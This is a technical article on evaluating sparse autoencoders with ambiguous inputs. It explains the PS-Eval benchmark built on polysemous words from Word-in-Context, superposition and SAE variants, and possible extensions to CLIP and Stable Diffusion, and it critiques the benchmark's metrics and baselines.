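# Testing sparse autoencoders with ambiguous prompts and images: from text benchmarks to Stable Diffusion and CLIP

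## Ambiguous words, mixed neurons and the models involved

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, to rewrite those signals as "features" that ideally each mean one thing. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Whether a feature means only one thing is hard to check, because there are no known correct answers to compare it with. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial substitute, a benchmark named PS-Eval. The benchmark gives a language model pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others, and tests whether the SAE's features follow the meaning. In an appendix,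 the paper suggests a similar test for two kinds of visual model, Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written prompts, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

### Words, neurons and pictures

A word with more than one meaning is polysemous. The standard example in PS-Eval is "space", which can mean outer space or a gap, such as one between teeth. Polysemy is a property of English and does not depend on any neural network. It rarely confuses readers in a full sentence, because the neighbouring words make the meaning clear.

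A neuron can be mixed, responding to different things even when each input is unambiguous. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes neurons in CLIP that fire, meaning they take a high value, for both cellphones and rulers. Such neurons are polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. A researcher who sees a polysemantic neuron fire cannot tell from that alone what is in the picture.

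Minegishi and colleagues distinguish "polysemous" from "polysemantic" in a footnote. The distinction matters because neither property implies the other. Cellphones and rulers activate the same neuron even though they have different names, and a network could in principle use a separate neuron for each sense of "space". PS-Eval rests on the assumption that polysemous words tend to produce polysemantic activations, which is plausible but needs an argument.

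A bistable image, such as the duck-rabbit, has two incompatible readings, both supported by the same lines. The rest of a sentence can show which meaning of "space" is intended, but nothing around the drawing does this for the image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* makes the related observation that an ordinary photograph can activate neurons with no further context, whereas a word needs surrounding text to fix its meaning. In text, the closest match to a bistable image is therefore probably a pun, or the word "space" on its own, rather than the sentences in PS-Eval.

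### Why a neuron would mix concepts

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out in detail. It starts from an assumption about how networks store concepts at all, namely that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is

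$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \cdots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction belonging to concept $i$.

A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. But if the angles need only be close to right angles, the number of available directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons, but when one concept is present, the others appear to be very slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few occur in any one input, because most of the possible interference then never occurs.

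In their smallest demonstration, they train a network to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When every concept is present in every input, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity (each concept is absent from 80% of inputs), it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

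In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A concept present at strength 1 therefore interferes with the other four, producing a reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along each of its two neighbours and $-0.81$ along each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the positive ones remain and have to be removed some other way.

On this account, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable. There are more directions than neurons, so they can't each line up with a separate neuron. Most concepts are therefore spread over several neurons, and most neurons help represent several concepts.

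It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". At least some mixed neurons may also have a different explanation. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that a network's random starting values can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than concepts, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Like the superposition hypothesis, SAEs also assume that each concept has one direction, but this assumption has exceptions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) cites work showing that language models arrange some time-related concepts in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

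### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the task is to recover the directions and strengths from only a large set of mixed activation vectors. This is a sparse coding problem, which predates the study of language models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recounts that Olshausen and Field used sparse coding of natural images to explain why simple cells in the visual system respond as they do.

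An SAE attacks the problem with two layers. In the notation of Minegishi and colleagues, the encoder and decoder are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector from the model under study. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ with one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of those entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each active entry by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximate copy of $\mathbf{x}$. The columns form the dictionary. The expansion factor is the ratio of features to input dimensions. PS-Eval uses 32 by default on GPT-2 small, a 2019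 OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional activations, which gives 24,576 features.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the active features' strengths, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The two terms conflict because, for a dictionary of fixed size, fewer active features usually means a worse copy. An SAE could halve the second term without changing the copy by halving every feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction. To prevent this, researchers constrain the lengths of the decoder's columns.

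The SAE's loss has no term for meaning, and nothing in it specifies concepts such as outer space or a ruler. If the features turn out to be interpretable, it is because using few of them per input happens to favour interpretable ones. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and PS-Eval exists because reconstruction error and sparsity may not answer it.

The penalty also makes the SAE always report a strength that is a little too low. In the simplest case, with a single feature whose true strength is 1, the SAE minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ and so reports a strength of $f = 1 - \lambda/2$.

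Several SAE variants are designed to fix this and related faults, mostly by changing $\sigma$. They differ, for example, in how they treat the pentagon's stray reading of 0.31.

- ReLU, the plainest choice, removes only negative values, so the 0.31 counts as an active feature. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.31 would get rid of it, but would also cut the genuine reading from 1 to 0.69.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, learns a threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 would drop the 0.31 and keep the whole 1. The penalty now counts active features and ignores their strengths. (A count gives no usable gradient for the threshold, so the training procedure has to estimate one.)
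- TopK, in the version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and zeroes the rest. This fixes the sparsity directly and needs no penalty. A later variation, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), shares the allowance across a batch of inputs, so that one input can use more features than another.
- Matryoshka SAEs leave $\sigma$ alone and change the reconstruction term. The first few features must rebuild the activation unaided, then a larger set that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary.

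The Matryoshka design addresses a problem that affects any test of meaning. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe how a large dictionary can break a general concept into pieces. In feature splitting, separate features for commas, periods and question marks replace a single feature for punctuation marks. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on some examples that a more specific feature covers. In one of their small language models, a feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the SAE had a feature for "Lily" alone. The Matryoshka design makes the early features reconstruct the model's activations without help from the later ones, which reduced absorption in their experiments but made reconstruction slightly worse.

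PS-Eval takes two sentences that share a word and compares the top feature for that word in each, meaning the feature with the highest activation. Suppose an SAE has one feature for gaps between teeth and another for clearings in a jungle. Two sentences that both use "space" to mean a gap could then have different top features, and PS-Eval would count an error even though each feature is perfectly monosemantic. Whether this is a fault in the SAE is debatable.

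### CLIP

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. In many versions, the image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and processes them much as a language model processes tokens (the words and word fragments it divides text into). The text encoder is a transformer that reads the caption. Each encoder produces a vector called an embedding, and both embeddings have the same number of dimensions, so the similarity of an image and a text can be measured as the cosine of the angle between them.

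Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. The encoders adjust so that the $N$ true pairings have high similarity and the $N^2 - N$ false ones have low similarity. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first logarithm measures how well CLIP picks the right text for an image, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for a text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held over a billion mismatched pairings. After training, CLIP can sort images into categories it was never explicitly trained on. It embeds the name of each category and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's.

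Polysemy caused problems for that procedure. The image collection ImageNet has one category for construction cranes and another for the birds, but CLIP's text encoder cannot distinguish them when given only the word "crane". In a collection of pet photographs, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but without context the word could as easily mean an athlete. For the pets, Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" after the name helped.

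CLIP's text encoder uses masked attention, so the activation at each token cannot reflect the tokens after it. In "a crane lifting a steel beam", the activation at "crane" cannot reflect the beam. Only later positions can, including the end marker from which CLIP takes its embedding of the whole text. PS-Eval reads activations at the ambiguous word itself, so repeating it on this encoder would require prompts that put the helpful context first.

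### Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion makes images by removing noise. Its design, latent diffusion, comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder first compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. (This autoencoder is unrelated to the SAE, despite the name: it exists to make images smaller, and an SAE makes activations longer.) Training then adds a random amount of noise to the latent, and a second network, the denoiser, learns to predict the noise that was added:

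$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $t$ the noise level and $\tau(y)$ the encoded prompt. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the denoiser repeatedly. Each pass is a denoising step. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the result to full size. The diffusion models that Rombach and colleagues were trying to speed up needed between 25 and 1,000 steps.

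The prompt enters through cross-attention. At several layers of the denoiser, each location in the image forms a query vector $Q$, and each token of the encoded prompt supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In words, every location compares its query with all the keys and receives a weighted mixture of the values, mostly from the tokens that match best. The part of the image that is turning into a bird can thus draw mainly on the token "crane". The denoiser never handles the words themselves. Everything it has to go on about their meaning comes from the vectors that the text encoder hands over.

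In Stable Diffusion that text encoder comes from CLIP. Rombach and colleagues had trained a text encoder together with the denoiser, but the Stable Diffusion releases plug in one that already exists. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, list the encoders for three generations of the model (OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP):

| Model | Text encoder | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
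| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | 768 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 1,024 |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG together | 2,048 |

So an ambiguous prompt reaches these image generators through the same kind of encoder that failed to disambiguate "crane". If the encoder's output already represents only the bird, an SAE trained on the denoiser will show bird features, but these are little evidence of whether the denoiser could have distinguished the two senses.

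Newer generators have moved away from this arrangement. According to *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX added T5, a larger text encoder trained on language alone, and Qwen-Image uses a full language model. *i1* (2026) compared encoders within a single image generator and found that T5Gemma, a recent descendant of T5, did better than CLIP-style ones. Results on ambiguous prompts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 may well not hold for these systems.

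### The proposal to extend PS-Eval

Minegishi and colleagues discuss the visual version in one paragraph of an appendix titled "Extended Discussion". For image generation, they cite *One-Step is Enough*, in which Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Because the model depends on text, Minegishi and colleagues suggest giving it polysemous prompts and analysing its responses. For CLIP, they suggest using images with multiple interpretations, starting with a set of optical illusions that Shahgir and colleagues published in 2024. They think both approaches could work "provided that input ambiguity and context-specific challenges are carefully addressed".

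The text benchmark uses pairs of sentences already labeled as having the same meaning or different meanings. One can write pairs of prompts in the same way, but a generated image has many locations and usually several denoising steps, and the paragraph doesn't specify which of them to check for the top feature. Illusions are harder to test because a bistable image holds both readings at once, which leaves no pair to compare and no label for the SAE to match. Many optical illusions are also not bistable. For example, two equal lines that look unequal have only one reading, which is wrong.

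Nobody appears to have published a full visual version of PS-Eval by late 2026. The closest work to its image half is *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026), which applies SAEs trained on CLIP to bistable images. It uses these images for a different reason than the one in the appendix. An ordinary image can show whether a feature detects its object, but only an image with two readings makes the features for those readings compete.

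## PS-Eval: how the text benchmark works and what it found

PS-Eval takes its sentences and correct answers from an older dataset, Word-in-Context, so the quality of that dataset limits how meaningful PS-Eval scores can be.

### The sentence pairs

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) introduced Word-in-Context (WiC) to test whether a model's representation of a word changes with the text around it. Each item shows a noun or verb in two short texts, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "justify" has different meanings in "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means", while "air" counts as having the same meaning in "Air pollution" and "Open a window and let in some air".

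The texts are example sentences from three dictionary-like resources, WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary. Two examples of a word form a same-sense pair if they are listed under the same sense, and a different-sense pair otherwise. WordNet divides meanings finely, with more than 40 senses for the verb "run", so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were close neighbours in WordNet or shared one of its 44 broad categories. Annotators working without a dictionary agreed with the labels on 80% of the remaining pairs they checked, compared with 57% of a sample of the removed pairs, which suggests that the pruning helped.

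Even so, one label in five conflicts with an ordinary reader's judgement. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026), co-written by both creators of WiC, tested six open language models on new pairs built from WordNet and found a similar problem. Annotators re-examined 140 answers marked wrong and agreed with the model on 76. The models got roughly three pairs in ten wrong, so annotators would dispute the label for perhaps one answer in six overall. An SAE whose top features perfectly followed a careful reader's judgement would therefore probably score around 0.8 on such pairs.

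For PS-Eval, Minegishi and colleagues kept pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. This left 1,112 pairs, of which 556 use the word in different senses (poly-context pairs) and 556 in the same sense (mono-context pairs).

### From a sentence to a top feature

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so in "The space between his teeth" the activation at "space" cannot reflect the teeth. Minegishi and colleagues therefore use a template that adds "The", the target word and "means" after each sentence, giving "The space between his teeth. The space means". The second "space" comes after all the context that could settle its meaning. The paper does not specify which occurrence supplies the activation, but it is presumably the second, since the template would otherwise have little point.

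PS-Eval runs GPT-2 small on this text and finds the SAE's most active feature at the target word, by default in layer 4 of 12. A pair's result depends only on whether this top feature is the same in both sentences. The size of its lead over the other active features doesn't affect the result, and neither do differences in those other features between the sentences.

Minegishi and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on WiC itself, which is very little text for training an SAE. WiC has only 7,466 pairs of mostly short sentences, and training ran for 200,000 steps of 8,192 activations, so it must have repeated the same sentences thousands of times. The team also trained some SAEs on RedPajama, a large collection of general text. With these SAEs, same-sense pairs had the same top feature more often, but a shared top feature was a less reliable sign of a shared meaning.

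### Four counts and the scores built on them

Each pair has one of four outcomes. PS-Eval calls a pair "positive" if its two top features are the same, and "true" if this result agrees with the label. The counts below are for a public SAE for GPT-2 small, which Joseph Bloom released separately from the benchmark. Minegishi and colleagues report its scores but not its counts, so the counts here come from those scores and the 556 pairs of each kind, and are accurate to within about three.

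| | Same-sense pairs | Different-sense pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 523 (true positives, TP) | 345 (false positives, FP) |
| Different top feature | 33 (false negatives, FN) | 211 (true negatives, TN) |

The main scores follow from these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{523}{556} \approx 0.94$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} = \frac{211}{556} \approx 0.38$$

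$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{523}{868} \approx 0.60$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN} = \frac{734}{1112} \approx 0.66$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

All five values match the published ones, so the rebuilt table is probably right.

An appendix also reports the fraction of pairs with different top features that are true negatives, $TN/(TN+FN) = 211/244 \approx 0.86$. The paper calls this fraction sensitivity, though that term usually means recall, as it does in another of the paper's tables. D-F1 is the harmonic mean of this fraction and specificity, about 0.53 here. Average-F1 is the mean of D-F1 and the ordinary $F_1$, about 0.63.

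The counts are more informative than the accuracy of 0.66. The top feature stayed the same in 868 of the 1,112 pairs, but the meaning was the same in only 60% of those, compared with 50% of the whole set. When the top feature changed, the meaning had changed in 86% of cases. A change of top feature is therefore fairly good evidence of a change in meaning, but it occurs in only 38% of the pairs where the meaning differs. One possible reason is that many features respond to the word's spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that 18–32% of the active features in open GPT-2 SAEs respond about equally to both meanings of a word.

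Unclear labels probably don't fully explain this lopsided result, because language models that answer the question in words make the opposite mistake. Zhou and colleagues ran a test with more clearly separated senses, in which their six models answered without a list of possible senses and without writing out any reasoning. On average, the models correctly identified 94% of the different-sense pairs but only 56% of the same-sense pairs.

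### What an SAE blind to meaning would score

Suppose an SAE gives a pair the same top feature with probability $p$, whatever the word means in the two sentences. Its recall is then $p$ and its specificity $1-p$. PS-Eval has equally many pairs of each kind, so accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, which is 0.5 for every $p$. Precision is also 0.5. But

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+2p},$$

which grows with $p$. An SAE that always gives the same top feature has $p = 1$ and scores $2/3 \approx 0.667$, while one that never does scores 0. $F_1$ has no single chance level, because it leaves out the true negatives.

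Minegishi and colleagues do not report this always-same baseline. They warn against relying on specificity alone and recommend accuracy or $F_1$ as safer choices. Accuracy is a safe choice, but $F_1$ is safe only when compared with 0.667, the baseline's score. Average-F1 would also work, since no value of $p$ raises it above 0.5.

Their warning about specificity comes from a different baseline, an SAE that picks its top feature at random from all 24,576. The calculation contains a mistake. Minegishi and colleagues take the probability that two sentences get the same feature to be one over the number of possible pairs of different features:

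$$\frac{1}{\binom{24576}{2}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Whichever feature comes up for one sentence, though, the other sentence has one chance in 24,576 of matching it, so the probability should be

$$\frac{1}{24576} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This is about 12,000 times larger, but it makes no practical difference. The expected numbers of true positives and false positives are both $556/24576 \approx 0.02$. Accuracy is still 0.5, specificity is above 0.9999 and $F_1$ is below 0.0001, so a useless SAE can still have almost perfect specificity.

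The always-same baseline is probably the more relevant one. The two sentences in a pair share a word and end with the same template, so an SAE that doesn't distinguish the word's meanings is likely to have the same top feature for both.

There is also sampling error to consider. If an SAE has an even chance of being right on each of 1,112 independent pairs, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

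$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1112}} \approx 0.015,$$

so about 95% of such SAEs would score between 0.47 and 0.53. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because some words and sentences appear in more than one pair. Bloom's SAE, at 0.66, is more than ten standard deviations above chance. Its top features carry some information about word sense, even though they miss most changes of meaning.

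### Larger dictionaries

In the main experiment on dictionary size, Minegishi and colleagues varied the expansion factor and measured accuracy:

| Expansion factor | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.601 | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Layer 6 | 0.498 | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

A bigger dictionary helps at first. From 8 to 64, layer 4 gains about 74 correct pairs, which is more than sampling error would easily produce. The authors also conclude that accuracy levels off around 64 and suggest that there is an optimal size. The evidence for that is thin. The drop from 64 to 128 in layer 4 amounts to ten pairs, and in layer 6 accuracy is still rising at 128. Training the same SAE again from a different random start would probably shift the figures a little too. (In another benchmark suite, SAEBench, scores can vary even when the SAE stays the same and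 only the metric's random seed changes, as Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*)

The sparsity penalty also helps. An autoencoder trained without it did worse on accuracy, precision, recall and $F_1$, with the largest gap in recall. This is some evidence for the idea behind SAEs that using few features per input favours features with a clear meaning.

### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

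JumpReLU and TopK usually give a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error than plain ReLU. But on PS-Eval, Minegishi and colleagues rank the three by $F_1$, from best to worst, as ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. They argue that a better trade-off does not necessarily separate meanings better, though this claim depends heavily on the choice of $F_1$.

The table below shows the published figures for layer 4. "STE" (straight-through estimator) is the method used in training to estimate a gradient for JumpReLU's threshold, and the number after it is the threshold's starting value. The last column is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from precision and recall because the two kinds of pair are equally common.

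| SAE | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.659 | 0.903 | 0.762 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU-STE, 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU-STE, 0.0001 | 0.496 | 0.980 | 0.659 | 0.49 |
| TopK, $k=384$ | 0.694 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.67 |
| TopK, $k=96$ | 0.525 | 0.881 | 0.649 | 0.54 |
| TopK, $k=192$ | 0.522 | 0.754 | 0.617 | 0.53 |
| Always the same top feature | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

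The better JumpReLU-STE result only matches the always-same baseline. With a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, this SAE gave both members of nearly every pair the same top feature, whether or not the word's sense matched, so its top features carried no usable information about the sense. It still has a higher $F_1$ than TopK with $k=384$, although TopK is far more accurate. ReLU ranks first on both metrics, but the order of the other two depends on the metric, at least for the STE version of JumpReLU, the only version with published figures of this kind.

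One appendix caption contradicts the main text by describing JumpReLU as better than both ReLU and TopK on $F_1$, precision and recall. The caption is probably left over from an earlier draft, because it belongs to a figure about expansion factors and the published $F_1$ scores support the main text.

Other numbers are harder to reconcile. The ReLU row implies an accuracy of 0.72, but the experiment on dictionary size gives 0.659 for what looks like the same SAE (layer 4, expansion factor 32). The paper does not explain this difference of more than 60 pairs. At layer 6, four of the six published $F_1$ scores do not match the precision and recall beside them. ReLU's score, for example, should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.75. These discrepancies don't overturn ReLU's lead, but small differences between SAEs in these tables don't deserve much weight.

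It also isn't obvious why the activation function should matter so much. TopK always keeps the largest activation, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and JumpReLU removes it only if it falls below a threshold, which is unlikely for the largest of 24,576 values. With a fixed encoder, all three would nearly always pick the same top feature, so the differences must come from training, where the activation function affects which features the SAE learns. That makes the large gap between $k=384$ and $k=192$ puzzling, and it would need to be replicated in several training runs before it could support a theory.

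Another reason for caution is that these SAEs are not very sparse. Minegishi and colleagues report that their ReLU SAE uses an average of 531 active features per input to rebuild an activation of only 768 numbers, and that the JumpReLU versions average between 729 and 831. Their TopK SAEs keep 96, 192 or 384. The SAEs for GPT-2 small in *PolySAE* (2026) keep 64, and the ranking may not hold for SAEs that sparse.

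### Layers and components

Researchers can also use PS-Eval to study the language model itself. If the top feature starts to follow a word's meaning at a certain depth, that may be where the model determines the meaning. Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and found that specificity rises from about layer 6. Reconstruction error and the number of active features also rise with depth. They interpret these results to mean that the model gradually separates the senses of a word, and that reconstruction error is a misleading measure of the deeper SAEs' quality.

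The random baseline suggests that specificity might also rise because an SAE fits its layer badly and picks its top features more erratically. Recall would then fall. The published precision and recall of the ReLU SAEs allow a check for two layers. From layer 4 to layer 6, specificity rises from about 0.53 to 0.61, but recall falls from 0.90 to 0.81, and accuracy goes from about 0.72 to 0.71. The layer 6 SAE changes its top feature more often for both kinds of pair and is no better at telling them apart. It is still quite plausible that deeper layers represent word senses more clearly, since they have had more chance to use the context, but the rise in specificity does not show this.

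The comparison within a layer has the same weakness. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in layer 4. The attention SAE had markedly higher specificity than the other two but a lower $F_1$. They conclude that attention helps distinguish the senses of a word.

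This is almost certainly true, because "astronauts" can influence the activation at "space" only through attention. But high specificity and a low $F_1$ don't establish it, because an SAE with erratic top features would also produce those scores. Accuracy would be a better measure, but the main text bases its comparison on specificity and $F_1$.

### SAEs for other language models

Minegishi and colleagues tested two more publicly available SAEs, one for Pythia 70M, a small research model, and one for Gemma2-2B, a much larger model from Google. Both did worse than Bloom's SAE for GPT-2 small:

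| Language model | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M, layer 4 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Gemma2-2B, layer 20 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The paper concludes from this that SAEs for larger or newer models do not always do better, and that SAE settings need tuning for each model. The accuracies for Pythia and Gemma are both within sampling error of chance. The Gemma SAE gave the same top feature to 74% of same-sense pairs and 70% of different-sense pairs. A blind SAE that gave the same top feature to 74% of all pairs ($p = 0.74$) would have an $F_1$ of 0.60, the same as the published score.

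The Gemma result covers one SAE at one layer and counts only the top feature, so Gemma may still tell the senses of "space" apart, and its SAE may even have features for them. For example, a feature for outer space could be active in exactly the right sentences but always rank second. The Pythia SAE seems to be for attention output, judging by its repository name, and attention also had the lowest $F_1$ on GPT-2.

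### Do SAE features separate senses better than the model's own activations?

An SAE can only use information that is in the language model's activations. To show that SAEs add something, Minegishi and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the two sentences of each different-sense pair, once using GPT-2's activations and once using all the SAE features. Cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. The distances were small for the activations and much larger for the features. They conclude that the SAE disentangles the different meanings.

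To tell whether an SAE distinguishes a word's meanings, we need to measure how well distance separates different-sense pairs from same-sense pairs. If the SAE pushes both kinds of pair further apart, a larger distance between different-sense pairs isn't evidence that it distinguishes meanings.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados ran a test of this kind on WiC, using the internal vectors of several older language models. They counted a pair as same-sense if the cosine distance between its two vectors was below a threshold tuned on separate data. BERT-large, a 2018 model from Google, reached 65.5% accuracy. Averaging the vectors of all the words in each sentence, regardless of which was the target, reached 58.7%. These numbers are not directly comparable with PS-Eval's, since PS-Eval uses a different selection of pairs and tunes no threshold. Still, 0.66 seems an unremarkable score in light of them,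 and topic overlap between the two sentences may account for part of it. The missing comparison is the same threshold test on GPT-2 small's activations.

### What the top features stand for

PS-Eval counts a change of top feature as a success whatever the two features represent, so one could respond to full stops and the other to French words. Minegishi and colleagues therefore examined some of the features with the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020. A language model ends with a matrix that converts its last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to earlier activations or, in this case, to the direction of a single SAE feature. The tokens with the highest scores give an idea of what the feature represents.

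In one convincing example, the highest-scoring tokens for "space" in the sentence about astronauts include "flight", "shuttle", "gravity" and "craft". When "space" means the gap between teeth, they include "Layout", "occupied", "vacated" and "occupancy", although "shuttle" also appears. Given both lists, GPT-4 classified the word's meanings as different and described them sensibly.

The paper gives two weaker examples, both for "ball". The top tokens for a sentence about a dance are "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine", "park", "asso" and "asted", and the paper links "park" to a social gathering. A simpler reading is that the feature concerns spelling, since several of these tokens are endings that turn "ball" into another word, as in "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The tokens for the other sentence, about a ball rolling into a pocket, fit better and include "player" and "handler".

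For "save", the paper links one feature to saving data because "Cache" is among its top tokens, but the sentence is about keeping old family photographs in a drawer. PS-Eval would count the "ball" and "save" pairs as correct because the top features differ within each pair, but only the "space" pair has two features that clearly match the word's two senses.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the pattern "does not consistently generalize across all samples or LLMs", and that the top feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. They suggest measuring the similarity between all the features of the two sentences instead of comparing only the top feature.

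## Whether input with two meanings tests for mixed neurons

PS-Eval gives an SAE a low score when its top feature fails to follow the meaning of a word. It takes four assumptions to get from that score to a conclusion about mixed neurons, though Minegishi and colleagues do not set them out in this form:

1. A polysemous word produces activations in which neurons mix several meanings.
2. A good SAE has a separate feature for each sense of the word.
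3. The feature for the sense is the most active one at the word.
4. If the top feature does not follow the sense, the fault lies with the SAE, because the language model had already separated the senses at that layer.

None of these holds in general.

### Do ambiguous words produce mixed activations?

Minegishi and colleagues support the first assumption only by citing another paper. The best evidence comes from older work on word vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied methods that give each word a single fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. They argue that the vector for a word like "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses:

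$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \cdots$$

Here $v_{\text{tie1}}$ is the vector the clothing sense of "tie" would have if it had its own spelling. Under their model of how text arises, the weights are the relative frequencies of the senses. If "tie" had only two senses, and meant clothing three times as often as a drawn match, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

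To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses, trained new vectors and compared them with the predicted sums. The average cosine similarity was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions would have a similarity near zero.

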